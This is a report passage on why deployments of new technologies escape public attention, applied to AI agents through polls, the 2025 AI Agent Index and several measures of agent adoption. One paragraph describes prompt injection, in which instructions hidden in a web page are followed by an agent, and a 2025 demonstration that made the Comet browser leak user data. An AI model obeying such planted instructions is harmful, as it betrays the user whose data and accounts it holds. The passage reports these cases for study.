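Culpepper, Lee and Shandler tested how news of a scandal changes people's opinions. They surveyed 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and invited them to a second survey ten days later. In the second survey, some read a realistic news article about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the rest read a neutral one about a retailer. Those who read about the scandal came to see regulating technology companies as more important to them personally, by an average of 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Reading about it also raised support for regulation, by 0.10 points in Britain and 0.32 in the United States. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, the share who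 strongly supported regulation rose from 36% to 50%. *Banklash*, an earlier study by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, found that news of bank scandals also increases support for regulation.

One result complicates the earthquake comparison. Support for regulation rose by about 0.13 points among the people who were angriest at technology companies beforehand, and by 0.32 among people with little prior anger. If scandals only released existing anger, the angriest should have reacted most, though they may have had less room to move up the scale. But the people for whom the issue became more important after reading the article had lower trust in government than other readers and felt less able to influence big business. So the scandal seems to have given a general discontent a specific target, which is slightly different from releasing a concern people already had about technology.

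The experiment measured people's opinions right after they read an article they might have skipped in real life. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which could have angered readers by itself. The effect on people's willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician, was clear only in Germany and the United States.

Anger isn't enough to get a law passed, as Culpepper told Gultasli. Someone has to bring a proposal and keep pushing it, a role political scientists call the policy entrepreneur. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, was already pursuing a ballot measure on privacy when the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018. By June, legislators had passed a privacy law themselves, partly because they could amend their own law later. AEI's *Cambridge Analytica a Redux* notes that the law's text gives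 the scandal as a reason for passing it. When companies tried to weaken the law, Mactaggart returned in 2020 with a second ballot measure, which allows only amendments that strengthen it. About 56% of voters approved the measure.

Timing also helped in Europe. Grossmann's interview describes how lobbyists were steadily weakening the draft of the EU's main privacy law when Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how closely technology companies had worked with American and British intelligence. The European Parliament already had the draft before it and could make it stricter. Privacy advocates in the Obama administration had no bill ready, and by the time they produced one, the opportunity had passed.

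Having a draft ready also seems to have mattered in the six deployments. The SEC had proposed controls on brokers a few months before the flash crash and adopted them that November. The White House had been drafting rules on drone strikes since 2012, before the filibuster. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act nine months before the Facebook leak. Culpepper argues that anger over Cambridge Analytica helped the EU pass that law, so a scandal about personal data may have contributed to rules on ranking. After the Dallas killing in 2016, San Francisco had no draft and nobody was pressing for one, and the city made no rule until state law required it to decide.

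Scandals fail to build broad support for regulation when people can't agree on what went wrong. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler's *Media effects revisited* examines such a disagreement over the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Republicans and Democrats agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud, but left-leaning outlets blamed weak regulation, right-leaning ones blamed the founder's character, and their audiences drew different conclusions about new rules. Reports that ExxonMobil had understood climate change decades earlier raised support for regulation in Europe and among American Democrats, but not among Republicans, who already had firm views on the subject.

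Even successful reforms can erode. Congress tightened American banking law in 2010, after senators embarrassed Goldman Sachs with its own emails. In 2018 it loosened the law for a group of banks that included Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Culpepper calls scandals "temporary punctuations within a broader equilibrium of business dominance". The theory also explains less about drones and ground robots, which governments operate and which voters may judge along party lines.

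### How much six cases can show

The six cases can rule out the claim that secrecy or invisibility is always necessary, but they can't show how much each feature contributes. Eight features, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and six cases cover at most six of those. Some features also tend to occur together, because distant harm is usually invisible at home.

The choice of cases adds a second difficulty. This report includes four cases because they grew large with little debate, and two because they drew attention while small. It leaves out systems that spread quietly and never caused trouble. Spam filters, for example, decide which messages billions of people see, and few people have ever demanded a hearing about them. Culpepper and Lee face the same problem with scandals, and Lee concedes that the average effect of all scandals on policy may be small.

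Hindsight makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. The dispute about price protection stands out now because of the flash crash, but someone reading the financial press in 2005 would have found it alongside dozens of equally dry disputes that led to nothing.

The evidence on attention is also uneven. Tara McKelvey's article counts make the drone case fairly solid. For feeds, ground robots and robotaxis, the lags are estimated from the dates of well-known stories. Nobody has searched the same newspapers in the same way for all six cases.

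### Were these deployments really overlooked?

The public arguably knew about several of these deployments all along. Newspapers regularly mentioned drone strikes, and social media companies have been among the most heavily covered businesses in the world. But people were late to discuss the narrower questions of whether the strikes were legal, whom they killed, and how a company set the weights in its ranking.

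However, almost anything looks neglected if the question is narrow enough. The lag for feeds is thirteen years only if the earlier argument over echo chambers doesn't count. The drone case is stronger, because whether a government may lawfully kill someone is more than a technical detail.

Another objection is that low attention was reasonable because the systems worked. Electronic markets made trading cheaper, experiments have found that feeds have little or no measurable effect on political attitudes over a few months, and ground robots carry water to soldiers who would otherwise have to fetch it under fire. Legislators have limited time, and debating every useful system would leave less for the harmful ones.

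This objection is largely right for trading, but nobody outside the industry could have known that then. Economists first published a measure of the cost of the trading races in 2020, and the first results of Meta's experiments appeared in 2023. People who ignored these systems turned out to be mostly right about the average effects, but they had no good evidence for that at the time.

The objection fails for drone strikes. Most Americans approved of the strikes while newspapers seldom reported the civilian deaths. People paid little attention partly because they believed the strikes were working better than they were.

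## AI agents: a prominent subject with little-noticed deployments

Americans are much less happy with artificial intelligence (AI) than they were with drone strikes. Most think it is developing too fast, data centers became an issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, and even the heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown. But much of this discussion is about data centers or what AI may do in the future. AI agents already in use seem to get less attention. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments.

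### Widespread worry, low salience

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Answers about AI vary a good deal with the wording of the question, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that all recruited people at random.

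| Survey (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | More harm or more good | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

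Pew's positive figure is low partly because 37% of respondents said they were equally concerned and excited. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

AI does much worse when it has to compete with other issues. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, people could pick several issues as among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% picked the economy, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. Hardly anyone names AI when they have to come up with an answer themselves. Gallup asks every month what the country's most important problem is, and between March and September 2026 no more than 1% named the advance of computers and technology. Gallup's table has no separate line for AI, and people who fear losing a job to it may be counted under unemployment, but only 1%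 to 3% named that.

It is also unclear whether the arrival of agents made people more worried. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the share who were more concerned than excited at 37% in 2021 and 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Most of the best-known agents appeared, or gained the ability to act, in 2024 and 2025, when Pew's figure was flat. But Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Both polls were about AI in general, so neither trend shows what people think of agents.

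### Data centers and future dangers

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press report on the September poll, linked the poll to data centers, jobs and fears that AI could escape human control. A Minnesota truck driver, whose main worry was losing work to AI, imagined a highway full of self-driving trucks.

Data centers are the part of AI that people can easily see. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten American adults opposed having one nearby, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac: "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." San Francisco's robotaxis faced that test early, but an agent that handles a hospital's invoices may never face it because patients can't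 see it working.

It is hard to tell how much of the discussion about AI agents concerns those already in use. More than twice as many academic papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined, and more people searched for agents by name. Those figures show interest in the subject, but a paper about a new type of agent doesn't identify which employers or government offices use one. Finding out would require sorting news stories and hearings into those about agents used in particular places and those about AI in general.

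### The 2025 AI Agent Index

There is better evidence on what companies disclose. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 agents in detail. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, checked them against other lists, and kept those that met three sets of conditions on 31 December 2025:

- The agent could pursue a broad goal with little supervision, reliably use tools at least three times without further instructions, make changes on a computer, and adapt to new tasks.
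- It had at least 10,000 online searches, or 20,000 "stars" from programmers if its code was open, or its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several recognised groups of leading AI companies.
- Anyone could obtain it, use it without programming skills, and apply it to general tasks.

Twelve of the 30 are chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Five mainly operate a web browser, a phone or a computer for the user. The other 13 are business platforms where companies set up agents for tasks like sales and customer support.

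Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, using only public information, and a second person checked every entry. They sent the entries to the companies and allowed four weeks for corrections. About 23% responded in some way, but the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 agents.

The five-level scale of autonomy is based on what is left for the user to do. At level 1 the user operates the system, at level 2 the two work together, and at level 3 the agent mainly consults the user. At level 4 the user only approves certain steps, and at level 5 the user just watches. Chat agents mostly ranged from level 1 to 3, and browser agents from 4 to 5. Business agents were at level 1 or 2 while people were designing them, and between 3 and 5 once they were running. An incoming email or a database change can then start them without anyone asking.

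In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene while a task was running. Many people who want human control may not know that such products are on the market.

Eight of the 45 fields covered safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The missing share was largest for business agents (66%) and browser agents (60%), the two groups with the most autonomy, and smaller for chat agents (44%). The researchers found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine agents had published scores for how well they performed tasks.

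The amount of safety information varied widely between companies. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of these, while others relied on tests of the underlying model. Those tests are a poor substitute because a model with tools can delete a file or pay the wrong person, which it can't do if it can only write text.

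An empty field means only that Staufer and colleagues found nothing. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish none of the results, and the researchers did no testing of their own. Their data are also nearly a year old, which is a long time for these products. Since they studied products rather than customers, they could not determine how many agents were in use or where.

### New powers in old products

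All eight features that may have kept earlier deployments out of view apply to agents at least in part. Growth in small steps is one of the clearest. ChatGPT and Perplexity both came out in 2022 as services that answered questions. Their makers later added the ability to act, which existing users received as another update. The same ChatGPT window can now either explain how to book a hotel or go to a website and start booking it, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

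Businesses can adopt agents just as gradually. On HubSpot's platform, staff create one by filling in a template, and the agent can then work in the background. A sales manager can usually switch on an agent without anyone voting on it, whereas San Francisco's police could keep using robots only after a vote by the city's supervisors.

Secrecy also matters, but it explains less. Companies readily announce agents but are much less willing to publish how they tested them. Least is known about the agents that organisations build for their own use, which the index leaves out. Staufer and colleagues describe the internal agents at the leading AI companies as much more opaque than the products they studied. An outsider may easily learn that a software supplier sells agents to banks, but still not know whether a particular bank uses one to review loan applications.

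### Who can tell that an agent was involved

People who deal with an agent may notice nothing unusual, whereas Facebook's users could at least see the feed, even if they didn't know how Facebook had ranked it. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Business platforms generally leave that disclosure to the companies that use them. A person who complains to an online shop could therefore get a reply from an agent and never learn that no employee had read the complaint.

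Websites also have trouble telling agents from human visitors. Six of the agents identify themselves the same way the ordinary Chrome browser does, and Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Only ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to its requests that lets websites verify where they came from.

Few voters follow the technical rules for AI agents' visits to websites. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Perplexity argues that its assistant doesn't have to obey the file because it acts on a user's behalf, much as a human assistant would. Amazon objected that Perplexity's browser, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent, and sued the company in 2025. The dispute matters to the wider public because if agents can pass as human visitors, outsiders will find it very hard to count them.

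Even someone who notices an AI agent may not know whom to hold responsible, whereas people in San Francisco could read "Cruise" on the side of a driverless car. One company usually supplies the agent's model, another supplies the platform, and a third sets up the agent and gives it access to data. A platform company such as HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with an agent, and those customers can't inspect the model.

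### Hiring that never happens

Harm from agents may also be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts, ten leave in a year, and the firm hires only six replacements because AI agents now do some of the work. It ends the year with 96 analysts and has dismissed nobody. Four people miss out on jobs they would otherwise have had, but neither they nor reporters can tell who they are.

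A factory closure is easy to notice because it happens on a known date and often draws a crowd. If thousands of firms each hired fewer people because of AI agents, people could detect the loss only by comparing total employment with an estimate of how many jobs there would otherwise have been. Even then, it would be hard to attribute the loss to agents, because higher interest rates or a weak economy can also reduce hiring.

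Even so, workers are becoming more worried. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers thought technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year before. Far more people expect job losses to come later or to affect others. Nearly eight in ten told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

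### Popular tools, bigger news and future dangers

Agents probably get some protection from scrutiny because people like AI tools, but less than social networks had. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 40% of respondents expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Only 16% expected it to be good for society, and 23% expected it to be good for them. People were somewhat more hopeful about their own lives, where they can see what the tools do for them, but pessimists outnumbered optimists on both questions.

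Using AI doesn't seem to remove people's worry about it. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Culpepper and Thelen's idea of platform power predicts that politicians will hesitate to regulate a service that many people rely on. But they would have some public support for regulating AI, since Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

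There was bigger news than AI in 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities. Parties can draw attention to an issue, but neither American party has an obvious reason to campaign on AI. When the Associated Press and NORC asked whom people trusted more on AI, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

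A more dramatic future version of the technology also gets plenty of attention. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that such worries don't necessarily draw concern away from present uses. An AI that escaped human control would presumably be some kind of agent. Unlike the treaty talks on autonomous weapons, a debate about losing control of AI could therefore lead naturally to questions about systems already in use.

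### Users, advertising and incidents

Agents should also be easier to notice than the earlier cases. Ordinary people knowingly use many of them directly, which was never true of drones or trading algorithms. Their makers also advertise them to the public. Staufer and colleagues found companies advertising 12 of the 30 agents for research, 11 for automating business tasks, and seven for jobs like filling in forms, ordering and booking. But advertisements describe what an agent can do for its buyer, not how it might affect other people, such as someone whose insurance claim it handles.

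Incidents have made news as well. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. A typical weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent reading the page follows them as if they came from its user. In 2025 security researchers showed that such an attack could make Comet leak data from services the user had connected to it.

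In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw attracted much wider coverage. CNBC wrote of "buzz and fear globally", and other outlets warned about malware and privacy. Staufer and colleagues think OpenClaw arguably raised public concern about agents to a new high. But this coverage was mostly about the risks that one product posed to the people who installed it. Those users could remove it, but that didn't help people dealing with agents that somebody else had chosen.

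The attention lag for agents is short if stories about particular products count, perhaps a year or less from the surge of releases in 2025. If the lag ends only with sustained discussion of where organisations use agents and what they let agents decide, it may not have ended yet. Calculating its length requires knowing when it began, meaning when agents reached a given scale.

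## How the adoption of AI agents is measured

Nobody publishes a monthly count of what AI agents do like the one Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes for its ground robots. Researchers instead count what is easier to observe, such as the tools developers publish for agents, the actions one company's models take, the traces agents leave in software projects, and survey answers. The results can look contradictory. By one measure, 90% of agent activity is in software, but by another, 44% of working agents have a use in finance and banking.

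### Tools that anyone can count

An agent's tools are software that its language model can call, for instance to send an email. Developers often connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. They package the tools in small programs called MCP servers and publish many of these on GitHub, a code-sharing site where outsiders can look them up.

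Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers. Merlin Stein works at the University of Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do:

- Perception tools let it read or look something up, for instance by searching for concert tickets.
- Reasoning tools help it plan or analyse, as a calculator or a simulation does.
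- Action tools let it change something outside itself, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

People with graduate degrees in machine learning sorted samples of the tools without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. Most of that increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The share rose at least as sharply among servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists can't explain the trend.

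The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. Stein had download figures only for whole servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, someone who downloads it only to read files still adds nine uses to the action total. Also, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads on one of the two sites that supplied the figures, so misclassifying a few popular tools could noticeably change the result.

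The number of public tools grew from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026. Over those 13 months the doubling time was

T = 13 × ln 2 / ln(177,436 / 4,888) ≈ 2.5 months

That is faster than the 4.4 months for Ukraine's robot missions, but the comparison favors agents. The standard was only two months old in January 2025, so the count started from a tiny base. It is also cumulative, so it includes tools people have stopped using. Tools have also become much easier to make. The share of new servers with signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% to 62% over the same period. Finally, the Ukraine figure counts missions, while a new tool extends what agents can do without showing how often they do it.

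Downloads come closer to measuring use, and they grew even faster, from about 80,000 a month to 14 million. But they count installations rather than use. A programmer who hardly uses a tool but reinstalls it on a new virtual computer every morning may add twenty downloads a month, while a company that installed it once and calls it a million times a day adds only one. The download figures also cover only about a fifth of the servers, and they exclude tools that run remotely or come built into products like ChatGPT.

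Stein thinks the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. Software and IT servers make up 90% of downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, a platform that counts uses directly, so the downloads seem to somewhat overstate programmers' share of the activity.

### A trial with Britain's financial authorities

The British government has already tried using these records to watch for risks from agents that can make payments. Stein tracked the tools that let agents do this as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, and the AI Security Institute has continued the work with the Bank of England.

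Regulators worry that agents could make more cryptocurrency payments, which are subject to less oversight and harder to reverse. A more speculative fear is an "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw money at once because they reason alike.

A language model graded each server by how much control it gave an agent over payments. At the lowest level, the agent could only view information such as past invoices. At the second, it could create a payment request for somebody else to carry out. At the third, it could pay through a company such as PayPal, and at the highest, it could pay directly, as with a cryptocurrency wallet. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, doubling about every 2.6 months.

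This method's main advantage is early warning. A tool for using a wallet from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025. An official version followed in April, and Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website in mid-2025. When Stein compared the methods, surveys of regulated firms had still not detected such wallets. Similarly, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their products in April and August 2025, respectively.

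The count of 1,578 servers does not measure the value of the payments they carry, which could be a billion pounds or almost nothing. A regulator would need records from payment companies to find out, and Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions. Under this approach, officials would use tool counts to decide where to look, and interviews and usage data to learn what is happening there.

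The method may not stay useful for long. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but one that controls a web browser could be used to buy shares or check the weather. Such general-purpose tools already account for about half of downloads. If agents learn to write their own tools as needed, many tools will never appear in public.

### What an AI company can see

Telemetry is usage data that a product sends back to the company that runs it. It records real use, which download counts don't, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish.

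For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. The calls came through Anthropic's API, the connection that lets other companies' software use its models. The company's model, Claude, then read each call in context and judged what was going on:

- 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain steps.
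- 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer.
- Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

These results are fairly reassuring, but the 73% is an upper limit. When the researchers checked Claude's judgments, it was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes wrongly judged that a person was. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones, where it probably matters most. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the sample, which is still about 8,000 actions.

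Anthropic has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions. If a hospital's agent reads an invoice, checks it against a contract and then pays it, Anthropic receives several requests and can't be sure that they belong to one job. It also can't tell whether an accountant reviews the payment afterwards, or whether the invoice was real. Some of the riskiest actions in the sample, including apparent thefts of data, were probably security tests.

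The lack of session data also affects the breakdown by field. A coding job may involve hundreds of small edits, each counted as a call, while an agent answering a customer's complaint may need only two or three. The sample therefore measures the volume of agent activity, and software's share of deployments could be well below half.

The company can see whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Half of the time, Claude worked for less than about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. That figure barely changed over several months, and an average would not have shown the growth in the longest stretches of work. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users joined.

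Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Newer users let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, and argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action.

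Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the data fit it for programming, where people can test the result and usually undo a mistake. The conclusion is less convincing for work that is hard to check or leaves little time to step in, such as that of the air defence crews Bode and Watts studied.

A later release, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. This suggests that agents are moving into other office work through a product that people already have. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions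 on average.

That study left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person exchanging messages with it. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity, and the agent presumably has the most autonomy there. Anthropic also couldn't observe what happened after a session, such as whether anyone used the code.

Other companies have published less detailed figures. Stein cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. By late 2025, requests involving tools made up about 15% of all the text processed by models on OpenRouter. In a study of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, about 30% of queries concerned computing and mathematics, far below the shares for coding products. Each company's figures describe the people who chose its product, so they can't simply be added or averaged.

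### Traces in public software

Coding agents often leave marks in the projects they work on. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 public projects on GitHub for traces of 63 agents, using 196 detection rules of four kinds:

- 93 rules look for files that configure or instruct an agent, such as one called CLAUDE.md.
- 79 look for an agent's name among the authors of a commit, which is a saved set of changes.
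- 20 look for branches (separate lines of work within a project) with names that agents typically choose.
- 4 look for labels that mark a proposed change as an agent's work.

As of 21 February 2026, 15,467 projects had an agent's files or instructions to keep such files out of the public copy. Another 12,951 had neither but had commits that matched the rules. Together they make up 22.2% of the projects, which is the low estimate.

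The high estimate tries to account for use that leaves no trace. Among projects with an agent's files, only 61% also had commits that matched the rules. If the rules find the same proportion of users among projects without files, the true number there is

12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

and the total comes to 28.7%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. It assumes, for instance, that everyone who set up an agent's files went on to use the agent, when some may have tried it for an afternoon and given up.

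The rules seem accurate. When the researchers checked about 1,200 flagged files, commits and proposed changes by hand, they found nine clear errors and a few dozen borderline cases. They had already dropped some rules, such as one based on the filename CONVENTIONS.md. The makers of one agent recommend that name for files of instructions to the agent, but many projects use it for advice to human programmers.

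Missed cases are a bigger problem. Programmers can switch off the marks an agent leaves, or have an agent write the code and commit it under their own names. Projects about language models were especially likely to contain an agent's files, yet their share of agent commits was only average. Robbes and colleagues suspect that people who know these tools well are more likely to hide those marks.

However, a project counts as an adopter if it has even a single trace of agent use. Among projects with visible agent files, over a third had no detectable agent commits, and fewer than a fifth had agent help with more than 20% of commits. The sample also covers only fairly established projects, with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. It excludes companies' private code, where Robbes and colleagues think agents are probably more common because employers pay for the subscriptions.

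Even so, GitHub provides the best available starting date for an attention lag. If the threshold is agent use in one in five established public software projects, agents had passed it by February 2026, about a year after the first release of Claude Code. Adoption kept rising, and Anthropic reported in June that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Hospitals, insurers and government offices have no comparable public archive of their work, so nobody can date the spread of agents there in the same way.

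Even in software, measured adoption depends heavily on which traces researchers look for. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) rated 50 agents using 18 public signals, such as downloads, installations and posts on social media. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored zero for adoption because it had no public package or extension for the system to count. Robbes and colleagues roughly estimated that 6,000 of the projects they studied used Codex, which would make it the third most popular agent. Gao and colleagues say that a zero reflects the limits of their measurements, but a reader who saw only the ranking could easily conclude that hardly anyone used Codex.

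### Asking the people who build agents

Surveys can collect data on agents that leave no public trace. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in regular use or in a pilot.

People closely supervised most of these agents. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. Builders said they gave up some capability to keep the systems reliable. Several had started with agents for their own staff, because mistakes there did less damage and colleagues could catch them.

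The survey also differs from Anthropic's sample on where agents work. Among 69 deployed agents in the survey, 48% had uses in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services, with some agents counted in more than one category. In Anthropic's sample, finance accounted for at most a few per cent of tool calls. The two results can both be right because the survey counts deployments rather than actions. A bank's agent that handles a few hundred cases a day counts as one deployment, as does a coding agent that makes thousands of edits, but the bank's agent accounts for very few of the actions.

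Neither figure reliably estimates how common agents are in finance. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, so people enthusiastic about agents were probably more likely to answer. Companies with something to hide had no reason to take part. Every question was optional, and some results rest on fewer than 70 answers. Pan and colleagues treat the results as evidence of how teams approach the work, not of how widespread each practice is.

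The findings may also already be out of date. The survey closed in October 2025, just as the longest stretches of independent work in Claude Code were starting to get much longer. The answers can't show whether the typical limit is still ten steps.

### Official surveys ask about AI

Government statisticians, unlike the other researchers, can sample the whole economy. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the figure was 37%. The overall rate was 19.8% in the last of those surveys, which ended on 3 May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Poleg charts data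 up to 9 August by firm size in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, and the rates still range from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest.

The survey sampled about 1.2 million businesses, of which roughly 10% responded while the bureau was asking additional questions about AI (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). That produced about 117,000 responses, but if firms that use AI are more or less willing to answer than other firms, the large number of responses doesn't remove the bias.

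The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three American surveys that put AI adoption at 18%, about 41% and about 78%. The rates differ because of who was surveyed and how the answers were weighted. For example, if a tenth of firms use AI and those firms employ half of all workers, adoption is 10% when every firm counts equally but 50% when firms are weighted by employment. In the Census data, weighting by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%.

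Trends are also hard to follow because the Census Bureau changed its question about AI. Until November 2025, it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", so a firm using AI only for its marketing might have answered no. The new question is broader, so a chart that joins the old and new figures would show a jump partly caused by the change of wording.

The main problem with measuring agent adoption this way is that the headline question covers AI in general. A shop that uses a chatbot to polish its advertisements and a bank whose agents process loan applications both answer yes. The most common tasks for generative AI at work, all of which a chatbot or an agent can do, were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

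The question also can't detect a firm's move from chatbots to agents, because the firm was already answering yes. Firms that already use AI could be handing much more work to it without any change in the official rate. This probably partly explains why the share of firms using AI hardly moved between December and May, while downloads of agent tools had recently been doubling in less than two months.

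Managers may not know about all the AI use in their firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and that some of the workers' use happened without the firm formally adopting AI. It also found that AI had reduced employment in only 2% of firms, a figure that doesn't include people whom firms never hired.

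### Who can see what

Even the organisations that use agents often have only crude records of what the agents do. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, describes the dashboard that Microsoft offers companies whose staff use its Copilot assistant. The dashboard counts an employee as active if they took a single deliberate action in the past 28 days, so the total does not distinguish a person who tried Copilot once from one who relies on it all day. More detailed exports are available, but they too mostly measure how often people use Copilot.

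Time spent in AI tools would be a better measure for assistants but a poor one for agents. Young cites workplace monitoring data in which 57% of AI users spent under 1% of their working hours in AI tools. An agent that works through the night might do the work of several people and add almost nothing to the time staff spend in those tools. Young, who works at a consultancy, proposes a more detailed system for tracking how staff adopt AI, but has tested it only on synthetic data.

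The table compares what four groups can see. The customer is the organisation that uses the agent, and the developer is the company that made the underlying model. The entries are rough judgments based on the studies above.

| What there is to see | Public | Customer | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tools and their downloads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private tools | No | Its own | Partly, when its model calls them | Only by asking |
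| Which organisations use agents | A few, from announcements and public code | Only itself | Its own customers | Partly, but most surveys ask about AI in general |
| What an agent did, step by step | Rarely, outside public code | Yes, if it keeps good logs | Whole sessions in its own products, often single calls elsewhere | Only by asking |
| Whether a person checked the work | Rarely | Usually | Partly | Only by asking |
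| Agents built on downloaded models | Only if they leave public traces | Its own | No | Only by asking |
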